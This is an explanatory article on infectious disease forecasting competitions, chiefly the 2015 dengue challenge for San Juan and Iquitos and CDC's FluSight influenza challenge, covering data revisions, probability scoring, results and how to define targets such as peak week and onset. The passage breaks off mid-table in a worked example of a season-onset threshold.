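# Infectious disease forecasting competitions: fixed targets, regular revisions and what the scores can and cannot show

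## What a disease-forecasting competition is

In a disease-forecasting competition, often called a challenge, several teams forecast the same quantities for the same disease and the organisers score every forecast by the same rule. The organisers choose these quantities, called targets, before anyone submits a forecast. Some targets describe a whole season, such as the week in which cases peak, the height of that peak or the season's total. Others are short-term, such as hospital admissions one to three weeks ahead. Teams come from universities, companies and government agencies, and their methods range from a growth curve with two parameters to a simulation that tracks individual people. Since 2013, organisers have run competitions for influenza, chikungunya, dengue, Ebola, West Nile virus and COVID-19.

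### What the counts record

Teams forecast the numbers a surveillance system will report, not the number of infections. These numbers come from doctors, laboratories and hospitals, which send counts to health authorities. US influenza forecasting has relied mainly on two such systems. In the older one, ILINet, about 4,000 outpatient providers tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) each week how many of their patients had an influenza-like illness. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* defines this as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or a sore throat. The definition requires no laboratory test, so ILINet also counts patients whose symptoms come from other respiratory infections. It misses people with influenza who stay home.

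The other system counts hospital admissions. Every week, US hospitals must report how many newly admitted patients tested positive for influenza on the day of admission or in the 14 days before it. This count is more closely tied to the virus, and people planning beds can use it directly. It still omits people who were ill but never went to hospital and patients who weren't tested. CDC cautions that surveillance shows whether influenza is rising or falling but doesn't directly measure how many people are ill, which CDC estimates with a separate mathematical model. Johansson, Apfeldorf and colleagues (2019) used laboratory-confirmed dengue cases in *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics*, and they note that these also omit people who do not seek care, cannot get it or are misdiagnosed.

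Recent counts also change after publication because reports arrive late. These changes are called data revisions. In its *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), CDC noted on 2 December that fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week in 33 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. A forecaster who treats the first published count as final starts from an inaccurate number.

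Incidence is the number of new cases in a given period, usually a week. A season is a period of about a year, chosen to contain one epidemic. The US influenza season runs from week 40, around the start of October, to week 39 of the next year. For dengue, Johansson and colleagues started the season just after the week with the lowest average incidence, so it began in week 18 in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and in week 27 in Iquitos, Peru.

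Influenza returns nearly every winter, but the size and timing of its epidemics vary. CDC estimates that the disease put between 120,000 and 710,000 people in US hospitals each year from 2010 to 2025. Visits for influenza-like illness peaked in late December in the 2013–14 season, while in 2024–25 the share of laboratory tests positive for influenza peaked in the week ending 1 February, according to CDC's *Influenza Activity in the United States during the 2024–25 Season*. Nobody fully understands why some seasons are worse than others. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* lists the likely contributors: the dominant virus subtype, immunity from earlier infections and vaccination, temperature and humidity, vaccine effectiveness, and the timing of school holidays.

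Case counts for dengue, a mosquito-borne disease, vary even more. San Juan may confirm a few hundred cases in an entire quiet season and a similar number in one week at the peak of an epidemic. Several types of dengue virus circulate, and immunity to one affects infection with another, which may drive the larger epidemics that come every few years.

Occasionally there is almost no flu season. In 2020–21, a hospital network covering about 9% of the US population recorded 230 influenza admissions, compared with 19,302 the season before. CDC published no influenza forecasts that season because there was too little activity to produce stable ones, according to its *About Flu Forecasting*.

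### Probability forecasts and the terms that go with them

The simplest forecast is a single number, such as week 4 for the peak. A probability forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome, such as 35% for week 4, 20% for week 5 and 45% spread over the other weeks. Competitions collect probability forecasts in two main forms. In one, the organisers divide the outcomes into ranges, called bins, and each team gives every bin a probability. In the other, teams state quantiles, the values below which they expect the outcome to fall with a given probability. A pair of quantiles makes an interval. On 2 December 2026, CDC's combined forecast gave an interval of 14,200 to 53,300 influenza admissions for the week ending 19 December. The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom, and a single central estimate would not have shown a hospital planner this uncertainty.

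Suppose two teams name week 4 as the most likely peak, one with 90% confidence and the other with 20%, and the peak comes in week 9. Both guesses are off by five weeks, but only the first team gave planners a reason to ignore week 9. Scoring rules for probability forecasts reflect this difference because they depend on how much probability each team gave to the actual outcome.

Organisers want to score teams on outcomes that could not have shaped the models. One way is to hold back data from a past season, called a test season, while teams build their models. In the 2015 dengue competition, teams developed their models on data up to the 2008/2009 season, and the organisers tested them on the next four seasons. Such forecasts are retrospective because the season is already over. In a live competition, like CDC's for influenza, teams forecast a season still in progress, so the outcomes are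 not yet known.

A score means little without something to compare it with. The simplest comparison is a null model, which gives every bin the same probability, such as one chance in 52 for each possible peak week. A baseline model is a simple reference forecast that uses some past data. Fortune (2025) reported from CDC records that US influenza activity peaked in February in 17 of the 42 seasons from 1982–83 to 2023–24 and in December in nine, and that one season had no discernible peak. A baseline built on that record alone would give February about 41% and December about 22% every year, regardless of the early counts. A team with an elaborate model and live data should do better than this baseline, but it may not.

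An ensemble combines several models into one forecast. If one model puts the probability of a January peak at 20% and another puts it at 60%, their unweighted average is 40%. Some ensembles weight the models by past accuracy, and others take the median.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated team gives a 70% probability happen. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. The February baseline would be calibrated if past frequencies held, but it could never distinguish an early season from a late one. Johansson and colleagues therefore say that a good forecast should separate the outcomes that are likely this time from those that are not, and that its confidence should be accurate.

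### The problem that competitions answer

By the early 2010s there were many influenza models but no good way to choose among them. Rebecca Borchering of CDC described the problem at a modelling workshop, reported in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. Research groups forecast different targets, measured success differently and mostly published months or years after the season, so nobody could form an overall view in time to use it.

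Dengue research had the same problem, which Johansson and colleagues divide into five faults. Published forecasts had varying aims, often unconnected to a public health need. Few datasets were open to other researchers. Groups used different data and error measures, so their results could not be compared. Researchers generally scored only the single-number prediction and ignored how confident the forecaster had been. They also rarely tested a model on data that had not been used to build it, which Johansson and colleagues consider the most important test. Such testing matters because a model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce past epidemics closely and still fail on the next one.

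During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, many groups produced forecasts in real time, some of which helped to plan interventions and vaccine trials. After the epidemic subsided, it was hard to establish how well the models had done because the groups had made their predictions at different times, from different datasets, for different areas and on different assumptions (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018, *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*).

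Some of the best-known numbers were also conditional projections rather than forecasts in the strict sense. In September 2014, CDC modellers projected 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if the epidemic went unchecked. Because it did not go unchecked, the final count of more than 28,000 reported cases for the whole epidemic cannot show whether the projection was right. Competitions mostly keep to forecasts of what will actually happen, which can be checked against later data.

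A competition addresses these faults by giving every team the same data, targets, deadlines and scoring rule, and by testing forecasts against outcomes the teams have not seen. The earliest competitions met only some of these conditions.

### From the first influenza challenge to FluSight

Meteorologists held forecasting competitions well before epidemiologists did. *Results from the … Predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* (Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues, 2016) describes the first nationally coordinated attempt to forecast a US influenza season, which CDC organized. From December 2013 to March 2014, teams submitted forecasts every two weeks, nine times in all, for the start, peak, length and intensity of the season as ILINet would record them. CDC wanted to encourage new data sources, so each team had to use digital data, such as Twitter posts or internet searches. Sixteen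 teams registered, and nine, with 13 forecasts between them, met all the requirements.

Three reviewers marked the entries out of 100, with 65 marks for accuracy, timeliness and reliability, 25 for the strength of the method and 10 for geographical scope. Regional forecasts could earn up to 50 bonus points. A forecast counted as accurate if it fell within one week or one percentage point of the actual value. Jeffrey Shaman's team at Columbia University won the $75,000 prize.

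The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, then set a harder problem. Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe joint pain, had reached the Caribbean in December 2013 and was spreading through people with no immunity to it, so teams had no earlier seasons in the region to learn from. Between September 2014 and February 2015 they forecast the cumulative number of cases in each country of the Americas, and DARPA compared the forecasts with the counts that countries reported to the Pan American Health Organization. Thirty-eight participants remained at the final evaluation. Del Valle, McMahon and colleagues (2018) report in *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge* that the $150,000 first prize went to a simple model of how an outbreak's growth rate changes as its total rises, with parameters the winner set by hand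 for each country. A panel again awarded some of the marks, 20 out of 100, for the write-up of methods and data.

In 2015, probability forecasts and testing on unseen seasons became central to these competitions. That summer, several US agencies ran the dengue competition for San Juan and Iquitos, in which 16 teams gave a probability to every bin and a formula replaced the panel for scoring. CDC's influenza challenge was making similar changes. By the 2015–16 season, it collected weekly probability forecasts from 11 teams and scored them with a version of the logarithmic rule, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*.

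In the RAPIDD Ebola challenge, which the US National Institutes of Health led from September to December 2015, the organisers used a detailed model of Liberia's households to simulate four outbreaks. They left records missing and reports incomplete, as they would be in a real emergency, and designed the fourth outbreak so that control measures failed to stop it. Eight teams, each with its own model, forecast 140 targets at five points in the outbreaks. Simulation lets organisers know exactly what happened and control how much the teams see, which they cannot do in a real epidemic. However, a high score shows only that a method can forecast simulated outbreaks, and a real epidemic may behave in ways that the simulator's designers left out.

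During the COVID-19 pandemic, occasional forecasting contests developed into a continuous service. In early April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public repository to which teams sent forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. By 3 May 2022 it held over 92 million individual predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Researchers set up similar hubs for Germany and Poland and for Europe as a whole. A hub's main purpose is to give officials the latest forecasts, but it belongs in the history of forecasting competitions because every team forecasts the same targets in the same format, which lets researchers score all of them alike.

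CDC's influenza challenge, now called FluSight, has run every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21. In 2021–22 it switched to the national hospital admission counts because they give a more complete picture. On 2 December 2026, its ensemble combined 53 forecasts from 43 groups, including university laboratories, a state health department, Google and independent individuals. The groups forecast admissions for the current week and the two after it. CDC says such ensembles were among the most accurate forecasts in earlier influenza efforts but may miss rapid changes in trend.

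### What "test bed" means

Reich and colleagues call FluSight a testbed, both for learning how different models perform and for bringing them into decisions. A testbed lets people compare methods under the same conditions, which a competition provides. Viboud and colleagues use the word for the West African epidemic itself, which stretches it, since by their own account the forecasts from that epidemic were hard to compare afterwards.

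The winner of a forecasting competition may still be of little practical use. The 2013–14 challenge had a prizewinner, but only one of the 13 first forecasts, received on 2 December, placed the peak within a week of when it occurred. The median forecast placed it in the week of 26 January, but ILINet recorded it in late December. A health department relying on the median forecast would have been preparing for a peak that had passed a month earlier. Biggerstaff and colleagues concluded that forecasting had become technically feasible but needed to be more accurate before policymakers could rely on it.

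## One competition from start to finish: dengue, 2015

The Dengue Forecasting Project opened on 5 June 2015, when several US agencies published weekly dengue counts for San Juan, Puerto Rico, and Iquitos, Peru, and invited anyone aged 18 or over to forecast later seasons. It was part of the Predict the Next Pandemic Initiative, which the president's science adviser, John Holdren, had started to turn shared government data into forecasting tools. According to the White House's *Back to the Future* (2015), the larger dengue epidemics overwhelm medical services, so advance warning could save lives.

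Much of the data was new to outside researchers. CDC and the Puerto Rico Department of Health supplied the San Juan counts, and a US Navy medical research unit worked with the Peruvian government and US universities to supply the Iquitos counts. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) added temperature, rainfall, humidity and satellite measurements of vegetation. The organisers offered no prize money. According to the launch announcement, *Combating dengue with infectious disease forecasting* (US Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center, CDC and NOAA, 2015), finalists could attend a meeting at the White House but had to pay for their own travel. All teams could help write the final paper.

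The 16 entries were not fully independent. Each team could submit only one, but a person could help several teams. One participating laboratory built its own entry and also contributed component models to a team at Johns Hopkins University, according to its blog post *Dengue forecasting competition* (Nick, 2015). Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) led two of the 16 teams (LSHTM, *The dengue forecasting challenge*, 2019).

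### The counts and the targets

The organisers chose San Juan and Iquitos because both had weekly counts by virus type and matching climate data for many seasons. San Juan had 23 seasons and Iquitos had 13. The organisers set aside four seasons from each for testing, which left 19 and nine for building models. They trimmed the end of each December so that every year had 52 weeks.

Buczak, Baugher and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble method for dengue prediction*, noticed that in some years Iquitos reported no cases for three weeks around Christmas, in the middle of the season. They suspected that clinics had closed for the holidays, so they spread the cases from the following week back over the gap. In San Juan, laboratories could not always test every specimen. The organisers estimated the missing cases by assuming that untested specimens were positive as often as tested ones. If 25% of tested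 specimens were positive in a week when 40 went untested, they added 10 cases. Laboratories run out of capacity when many people are ill, so these estimates probably matter most in the largest epidemics.

The organisers worked with epidemiologists from regions with dengue to choose three seasonal targets that could guide decisions about mosquito control, public warnings and hospital staffing. The targets were the peak week, the peak incidence (the number of cases in that week) and the total number of cases in the season. For each target, every team gave a single best estimate and a probability for each bin.

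| Target | San Juan bins | Iquitos bins |
|---|---|---|
| Peak week | 52, one per week | 52, one per week |
| Peak incidence | 10 bins of 50 cases, plus 500 or more | 10 bins of 15 cases, plus 150 or more |
| Season total | 10 bins of 1,000 cases, plus a top bin above those | 10 bins of 100 cases, plus a top bin above those |

Johansson and colleagues say they set the upper limits about 50% above the highest values in the training data. This is true of San Juan's season total, where the highest value was 6,690 and the top bin started at 10,000. For San Juan's peak incidence, the highest value was 461 and the top bin started at 500, only 8% higher. An epidemic that peaked at 510 cases would have landed in the same bin as one that peaked at 900.

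### Two rounds of forecasts

Teams forecast each season 13 times, every four weeks from week 0, before there were any data from that season, to week 48. With three targets and two cities, this came to 78 forecasts per season. Over eight seasons, each team submitted 624 forecasts containing more than 15,000 probabilities.

The first round covered the last four training seasons, 2005/2006 to 2008/2009. Teams already had the data for these seasons, so they had to state that each forecast used only information from before its forecast date. They submitted these forecasts with a description of their model by 12 August. The organisers checked that each entry followed the rules and sent the qualifying teams the test data on 19 August. These teams then had until 2 September to forecast the 2009/2010 to 2012/2013 seasons with the same model.

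The teams received data for all four test seasons at once, so a team could have looked at the data for week 40 before making its week 12 forecast. To prevent this, the organisers relied on the short deadline, the commitment to one model and the teams' agreement not to look ahead.

The organisers added the null model, a baseline and an ensemble for comparison. The baseline was a standard seasonal time-series model that predicted cases from the latest count and from counts at the same time of year in earlier seasons. It had five parameters for San Juan and four for Iquitos, while some entries had dozens. The ensemble was a plain average of the probabilities from the 16 teams and the baseline.

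### How some of the entries worked

The entries ranged from a straight-line fit to a simulation of four virus types moving between people and mosquitoes. Buczak and colleagues, who worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and competed as Team B, combined many simple models of three kinds:

- Holt-Winters models track the current level of cases, the trend and the usual seasonal pattern, and give more weight to recent weeks. The team made 1,248 versions for the forecasts at week 0 by changing settings such as the assumed length of the seasonal cycle.
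- The method of analogues takes the most recent weeks of cases and rainfall, finds the most similar stretches in past data and averages what happened after them. In Iquitos the team compared stretches of four weeks and averaged the five closest matches.
- The historical models simply predicted the most common past outcome.

For each forecast, Team B measured each model's errors at the same time of year in the previous four seasons and kept the 300 most accurate models. More accurate models got more votes, so a model with half the error of the worst of the 300 got twice as many votes as the worst. Each bin's probability was its share of the votes. At week 0 of the 2009/2010 season in Iquitos, the team gave a 16% probability to a season total of 200–299 cases, 15% to 400–499 and 8% to 1,000 or more. By week 8 it had raised the probability of 400–499 cases to 24%.

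This method worked well when there were 11 bins but badly for peak week, which had 52. In the first half of the season, Team B's models predicted such similar peak weeks for Iquitos that their votes fell in only 14% of the bins, about seven weeks. The team therefore gave almost no probability to a peak a few weeks outside that range. Buczak and colleagues later suggested smoothing the votes across neighbouring weeks so that a near miss would still earn a reasonable score.

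Early in the season, Team E (VectorBiTE) forecast with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a smooth curve from data and how far the truth may lie from it. The model's inputs were the week of the season, the number of cases at the end of the previous season, a seasonal wave and an indicator of whether the current season was severe, which the team estimated as new counts arrived. The team simulated many possible courses for the rest of the season and counted how often each outcome occurred. Later in the season, once it had enough years of data, the team switched to a regression on recent cases, temperature, vegetation and El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

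Two other entries used very different methods. Team N, from the University of California, San Francisco, fitted straight lines relating the cases reported so far to the final outcome in past seasons, then spread its probabilities more widely to allow for surprises. Team I built a model with 128 compartments for people, one for each possible stage and sequence of infection with the four dengue types, and linked it to a model of the mosquito life cycle. Team N had the best early forecasts of the peak week in Iquitos, while Team I scored worse than the null model on five of the six combinations of city and target.

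### What the scores showed

The organisers scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct bin. Under this rule, a team does best, on average, by reporting what it believes. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. If the 2009/2010 season in Iquitos had ended with 450 cases, Team B's forecast at week 0 would have scored −1.92 and its forecast at week 8 would have scored −1.41. The null model scores −2.40 when it gives each of 11 bins about 9%, and −3.95 when it gives each of 52 weeks about 2%.

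The organisers compared teams by their average scores from weeks 0 to 24, because early forecasts are the most likely to affect decisions. But the median peak came in week 22.5 in San Juan and week 28 in Iquitos, so in about half of San Juan's seasons this window included some forecasts made after the peak.

Average logarithmic scores for weeks 0 to 24 of the test seasons:

| City and target | Null | Baseline | Ensemble | Best team | Best team in training seasons |
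|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Juan, peak week | −3.95 | −3.47 | −3.60 | E, −3.70 | O |
| San Juan, peak incidence | −2.40 | −1.43 | −1.68 | G, −1.23 | M |
| San Juan, season total | −2.40 | −2.15 | −2.13 | J, −1.99 | M |
| Iquitos, peak week | −3.95 | −2.55 | −3.10 | N, −2.96 | N |
| Iquitos, peak incidence | −2.40 | −2.88 | −2.14 | B, −1.85 | F |
| Iquitos, season total | −2.40 | −3.62 | −2.09 | B, −2.03 | C |

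Early forecasts were mostly poor. The 16 teams were each scored on six combinations of city and target, and only 26 of the 96 average scores beat the null model's, which came from treating every outcome as equally likely. Even some winning forecasts were only slightly better than the null model. Team E's winning score for San Juan's peak week corresponds to giving the correct week a probability of about 2.5%, against 1.9% for the null model. Team G, from the company Areté, did much better on San Juan's peak incidence, with a score corresponding to about 29%, against 9% for the null model.

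Most models improved as the season went on, many of them sharply around the time of the peak. This is partly because late forecasts are easier. If a city has reported 1,100 cases by week 40, its season total cannot be below 1,000. Some teams' scores stayed flat or fell late in the season, and Johansson and colleagues suspect that these models did not make full use of the new counts.

Many teams were also too confident. In the early test forecasts, nine of the 16 teams gave zero probability at least once to something that then happened. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which would have made a team's average minus infinity too, so the organisers replaced each of these zeros with 0.001, which scores −6.9. They did not apply this floor to tiny probabilities above zero when they calculated the averages, so a probability between zero and 0.001 scored worse than zero. As a result, Team G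 averaged −22.26 on the Iquitos peak week in the training seasons without ever giving the right answer exactly zero.

The ensemble was the only forecast to outscore the null model on all six combinations. Neither the baseline nor any single team did so on more than four. At least one team outscored the ensemble on five of the six, but no more than three teams did so on any one combination. Averaging protects against overconfidence, because an ensemble gives an outcome zero probability only if every forecast in it does. The simple baseline had the best score for peak week in both cities, but it scored worse than the null model on two of the Iquitos targets.

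Five teams shared the six wins, and some margins were very small. Team J, the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, won the San Juan season total with a score of −1.986 to Team G's −1.992, a lead that could easily be luck.

Training scores were a poor guide to test scores. Only Team N, for the Iquitos peak week, had the best score on the same target in both the training and test seasons. Team M had the best training scores for San Juan's peak incidence and season total, then finished last of the 16 teams on both in the test seasons. It made one forecast for the whole season and never updated it with new counts. Overfitting may explain some of the drop, but the San Juan test seasons were also harder to forecast, and the baseline's score for the season total there fell from −0.85 to −2.15. Once the organisers accounted for the size and timing of each peak, they found no clear difference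 between training and test seasons.

Peak week was a difficult target in two test seasons. San Juan had two peaks in 2009/2010 that differed by a single case, and the higher one came very late in the season. Team B's forecasts settled on the earlier peak and did not change. In Iquitos, the 2011/2012 season had three peaks and no unique highest week, so the organisers did not score peak week. Buczak and colleagues calculate that scoring it, with the first peak as the correct answer, would have raised Team B's Iquitos peak-week score from −6.4 to −4.9, still below the null model's score. Johansson and colleagues name peak incidence as the unscored target, probably by mistake, since the height of the peak is clear even when weeks tie.

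### What went with a better score

The organisers then used regression to estimate how much the score changed with each feature of a forecast, holding the other features constant. They included all 13 forecast dates and all eight seasons. A positive number in the table means a better score.

| Feature | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each week later in the season | +0.043 | 0.039 to 0.046 |
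| San Juan rather than Iquitos | +0.65 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| Peak one standard deviation higher | −0.43 | −0.49 to −0.37 |
| Peak one week later than usual for the city | −0.048 | −0.057 to −0.040 |
| Each extra bin | −0.026 | −0.029 to −0.022 |
| Team combined several models | +1.02 | 0.91 to 1.13 |
| Team used a mechanistic model | −0.65 | −0.80 to −0.49 |
| Team used climate data | −0.14 | −0.19 to −0.09 |

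A mechanistic model simulates how infection spreads, while a purely statistical one extrapolates from patterns in past data. The scores are logarithms, so a gain of 1.02 means giving the correct outcome about 2.8 times as much probability. The first five rows come from a regression that left out the teams' methods. When the organisers added the methods, San Juan's advantage shrank to 0.41.

Forecasts scored worse in seasons with higher or later peaks. Forecasts would be most valuable in seasons with high incidence, as Johansson and colleagues point out, but these were generally the hardest to forecast. Seasons with late peaks may be harder to predict, or they may only appear so because more of the 13 forecasts fall before the peak, when less is known.

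The intervals in the table are almost certainly too narrow because the regression treated closely related forecasts as separate observations. Its formula, given in the supplement by Johansson and colleagues, has no term linking forecasts from the same season or the same team. San Juan, for example, has one peak week per season, and 17 models each forecast it 13 times, so 221 scores in the regression depend on one event. The regression used more than 10,000 scores, but they came from only 16 location-seasons.

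The organisers started with a regression that estimated a separate effect for each season in each city. The differences were large: forecasts for San Juan scored 1.49 lower in 2012/2013 than in 2005/2006, and 0.45 higher in 2011/2012 than in 2005/2006. The organisers then replaced these effects with the height and timing of the peak, which made the model simpler but somewhat worse at predicting the scores. The simpler model treated anything else that made a season easy or hard as random variation between separate forecasts.

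The last three rows of the table also depend on how the organisers classified the entries. The supplement marks eight teams as combining several models, while the main paper counts seven. One of the eight is Team E, although it used one model early in the season and another later. The supplement also lists the baseline as using climate data, while the main paper describes it as using dengue counts alone. If the regression used that label, it counted a strong model without climate data among the climate models, which would make the penalty for climate data look smaller than it was.

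The organisers also compared calibration. Ensembles tended to be slightly better calibrated, and mechanistic and climate-based models slightly worse, but all three intervals included zero, so there may be no real difference. Across teams, better calibration was associated with better scores on every target. The baseline had the best calibration overall.

### Limits the organisers acknowledged

Two cities cannot represent all the places where dengue is common. Several dengue types had circulated in San Juan for decades, while new types had arrived in Iquitos more recently and replaced one another. San Juan also had 10 more seasons of data. Johansson and colleagues could not tell whether San Juan's better scores came from its longer record or its different history of dengue types.

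The forecasts were also retrospective. Teams worked with final counts, which recorded every case in the week the illness began. The competition therefore did not test how well they handled data revisions, one of the main difficulties of real-time forecasting.

The bins were another weak point, because the organisers knew of no objective way to set them so that scores on different targets could be compared. Peak week had 52 bins and the other targets had 11. The regression suggests that this difference explains the lower peak-week scores better than any greater difficulty in predicting timing. The organisers were also unsure how closely bins should match actual decisions, such as declaring an outbreak, because health authorities define outbreaks differently.

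The competition left some possible causes of epidemics largely untested. Suitable mosquito counts did not exist, so modellers who wanted to include mosquitoes had to simulate them. Data on virus types were available, but only two teams used them, and in different ways, so the organisers could not say whether the data improve forecasts. The 16 teams' methods and the baseline were also a small sample of the possible models. The complete datasets remain public in CDC's *Dengue Forecasting Project Data Repository*, so other researchers can test new methods on the same seasons, although the outcomes are now known.

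The organisers also saw early on that a ranking would not settle whether officials should use the forecasts. In July 2015, before the test forecasts came in, Chretien, George and Johansson wrote in *Evaluation of Forecast Models for Dengue* that it was unclear how good a forecast had to be to help decision-makers, or how to measure that. They proposed a working group to find an answer. Four years later, LSHTM described the competition as a pilot that had not led to routine dengue forecasting in local policy.

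## Fixing the targets before the season

An organiser must define each target so exactly that two people with the same data would reach the same answer. The dengue organisers encountered a season in which even "the week the epidemic peaks" had no answer. A complete definition specifies the quantity, place, data source, start and end of the season, treatment of ties, and version of the data used to determine the outcome.

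### Writing the definition

A weekly case count can group cases by the week people fell ill or the week their cases reached the authorities. The dengue organisers used the week of illness. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, used the week of reporting, because Germany had the date of first symptoms for only 50–70% of its cases and Poland published no such dates. Counts by reporting date seldom change afterwards, but forecasters have to predict reporting delays as well as the epidemic.

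Short-term targets also need a stated starting point. In FluSight's 2015–16 season, "one week ahead" meant one week after the latest published data. Those data were about a week old, so the target was the week that had just ended, and "two weeks ahead" was the current week. In the German-Polish study, "one week ahead" meant five days ahead.

Two sources may publish different figures for the same quantity. In the German-Polish study, some teams used data from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) for their models and others used data from Johns Hopkins University. Bracher and colleagues specified the ECDC data in advance as the main source for scoring, then repeated the scoring with the Johns Hopkins data and found similar overall results.

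A season should start when there is little disease, so that the boundary does not cut through an epidemic. In Iquitos, the dengue season started in calendar week 27 and the median peak came in week 28 of the season, in early January. A calendar-year season would have split a typical epidemic near its highest point. Organisers should also state the first week by number. Buczak and colleagues describe the dengue season as starting in the week with historically the fewest cases, while Johansson and colleagues started it one week later. The difference hardly matters at the quietest time of year, but a team that built its model on the wrong start week would shift every peak-week forecast by one bin.

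Three competitions had the peak week as a target but defined it differently. The last column comes from CDC's 2025–26 instructions to teams, *FluSight forecast hub*.

| | Dengue 2015 | FluSight 2015–16 | FluSight 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly value of | Laboratory-confirmed cases | Share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness | Laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions |
| Places | San Juan, Iquitos | The US and its ten health regions | The US, 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico |
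| Data source | Counts the organisers supplied | ILINet | National Healthcare Safety Network |
| Season | 52 weeks from week 18 (San Juan) or 27 (Iquitos) | 2015–16 | "2024–2025" |
| Ties | Peak week undefined | Every tied week is correct | Not scored |
| Deciding version | Final counts | Data for week 28, in mid-July 2016 | Reported counts, no date given |

The "2024–2025" in the last column is almost certainly left over from the previous year's instructions, since CDC defines peak incidence on the same page by the 2025–26 season. A later version of CDC's *FluSight forecast hub* moved the start of forecasting from 15 October to 19 November 2025 but kept the wrong season. Probably nobody forecast a season that was already over, but definitions copied from year to year need to be checked each time.

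### The decision behind each target

CDC's *Forecast Targets*, written for 2015–16, gives a reason for each target. A forecast of the season's start helps people decide when to get vaccinated, and prompts doctors to suspect influenza and treat hospitalised and high-risk patients early with antiviral drugs. A forecast of the peak week helps health departments promote vaccination before most people fall ill, and helps hospitals and pharmacies schedule staff. A forecast of the peak's height indicates how large a surge of patients to prepare for. Short-term forecasts cover the gap between the latest reported data and the long-range seasonal forecasts.

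The dengue organisers named uses for their three targets as a group, without matching each one to a decision. The season total probably suits purchases a health department makes once a year, such as insecticide and test kits, because it does not indicate when patients will arrive.

CDC's reasons for forecasting the peak week and the peak height are nearly the same, and neither includes a level or date at which a hospital would act differently. CDC wanted peak-week forecasts to support vaccination before most of the season's illness, but in 2015–16 forecasts of seasonal targets mostly began to improve substantially only two to four weeks before the event.

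An organiser could instead base the target on a decision the forecast would inform. If a hospital opens an extra ward when weekly admissions pass 300, the target could be whether admissions will pass 300 in any week before March. But another hospital's limit may be 180, and a competition can't run a separate target for each one. Asking for probabilities across the whole range of possible admissions is a reasonable compromise, since each user can add up the probabilities above their own limit.

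### Two weeks tie for the peak

Suppose a city reports these counts around the middle of its season:

| Week of season | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 31 | 44 | 58 | 71 | 66 | 63 | 71 | 52 | 38 |

Weeks 21 and 24 tie at 71 cases. Team A had given a probability of 40% to week 21 and 10% to week 24, and Team B had given 10% to week 21 and 30% to week 24. A laboratory then reports one more case for week 24, raising its count to 72. The table shows each team's logarithmic score, where closer to zero is better.

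| Treatment | Correct week | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie goes unscored | None | No score | No score |
| First tied week is correct | 21 | −0.92 | −2.30 |
| Both tied weeks are correct | 21 and 24 | −0.69 | −0.92 |
| After the late report | 24 | −2.30 | −1.20 |

Team A wins under either rule that scores the tie, but Team B wins after the late report, which changes the peak height and the season total by only one case each. An organiser who had not fixed both the tie rule and the version of the data used for scoring in advance would have to choose them knowing which team each choice favours.

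All of these tie rules have drawbacks. Naming the first week is arbitrary, but it always produces an answer. *Weather Regulates Location, Timing, and Intensity of Dengue Virus Transmission*, a study of dengue in Peru, uses this rule for areas including the province that contains Iquitos. Accepting every tied week makes the target easier. In 2015–16, ILINet recorded the same maximum in weeks 8 and 11 in Region 8, which includes Colorado. FluSight also gave credit for the week on either side of a peak, so probability on any of the six weeks from 7 to 12 counted as correct, instead of the usual three. Leaving ties unscored is fair to everyone, but it discards evidence, and one tie removes a quarter of the evidence for a city with four test seasons.

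This left Iquitos without a peak week in 2011/2012. Johansson and colleagues defined peak incidence as the number of cases in the peak week. Taken literally, this means a season without a peak week has no peak incidence, even though the data contain a highest weekly count. That wording may have left the organisers without a second target, which would explain why they name peak incidence as the unscored one. CDC avoided the problem in 2015–16 by defining peak intensity as the highest value reached in the season, without reference to the week.

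### A threshold for the start of the season

FluSight defined the onset week as the first of three consecutive weeks in which the share of visits for influenza-like illness was at or above a baseline. CDC published a separate baseline for each region because ordinary levels differ so much. In 2015–16 the baseline was 3.6% in Region 6, which includes Texas, and 1.4% in Region 8, where visits peaked at 2.2%. Region 8 would have had no onset under Region 6's baseline. Teams could also assign a probability to no onset.

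The three-week requirement keeps one unusual week from being counted as the start of the season, but it also delays confirmation. In 2015–16 the national onset was week 3, which nobody could confirm until the week 5 data came out in week 6.

The rule turns a small change in the data into a large change in the answer. Take an invented season with a baseline of 2.1%, the national figure for 2015–16:

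| Week | 50 | 51 | 52 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published (%) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| After late reports (%) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

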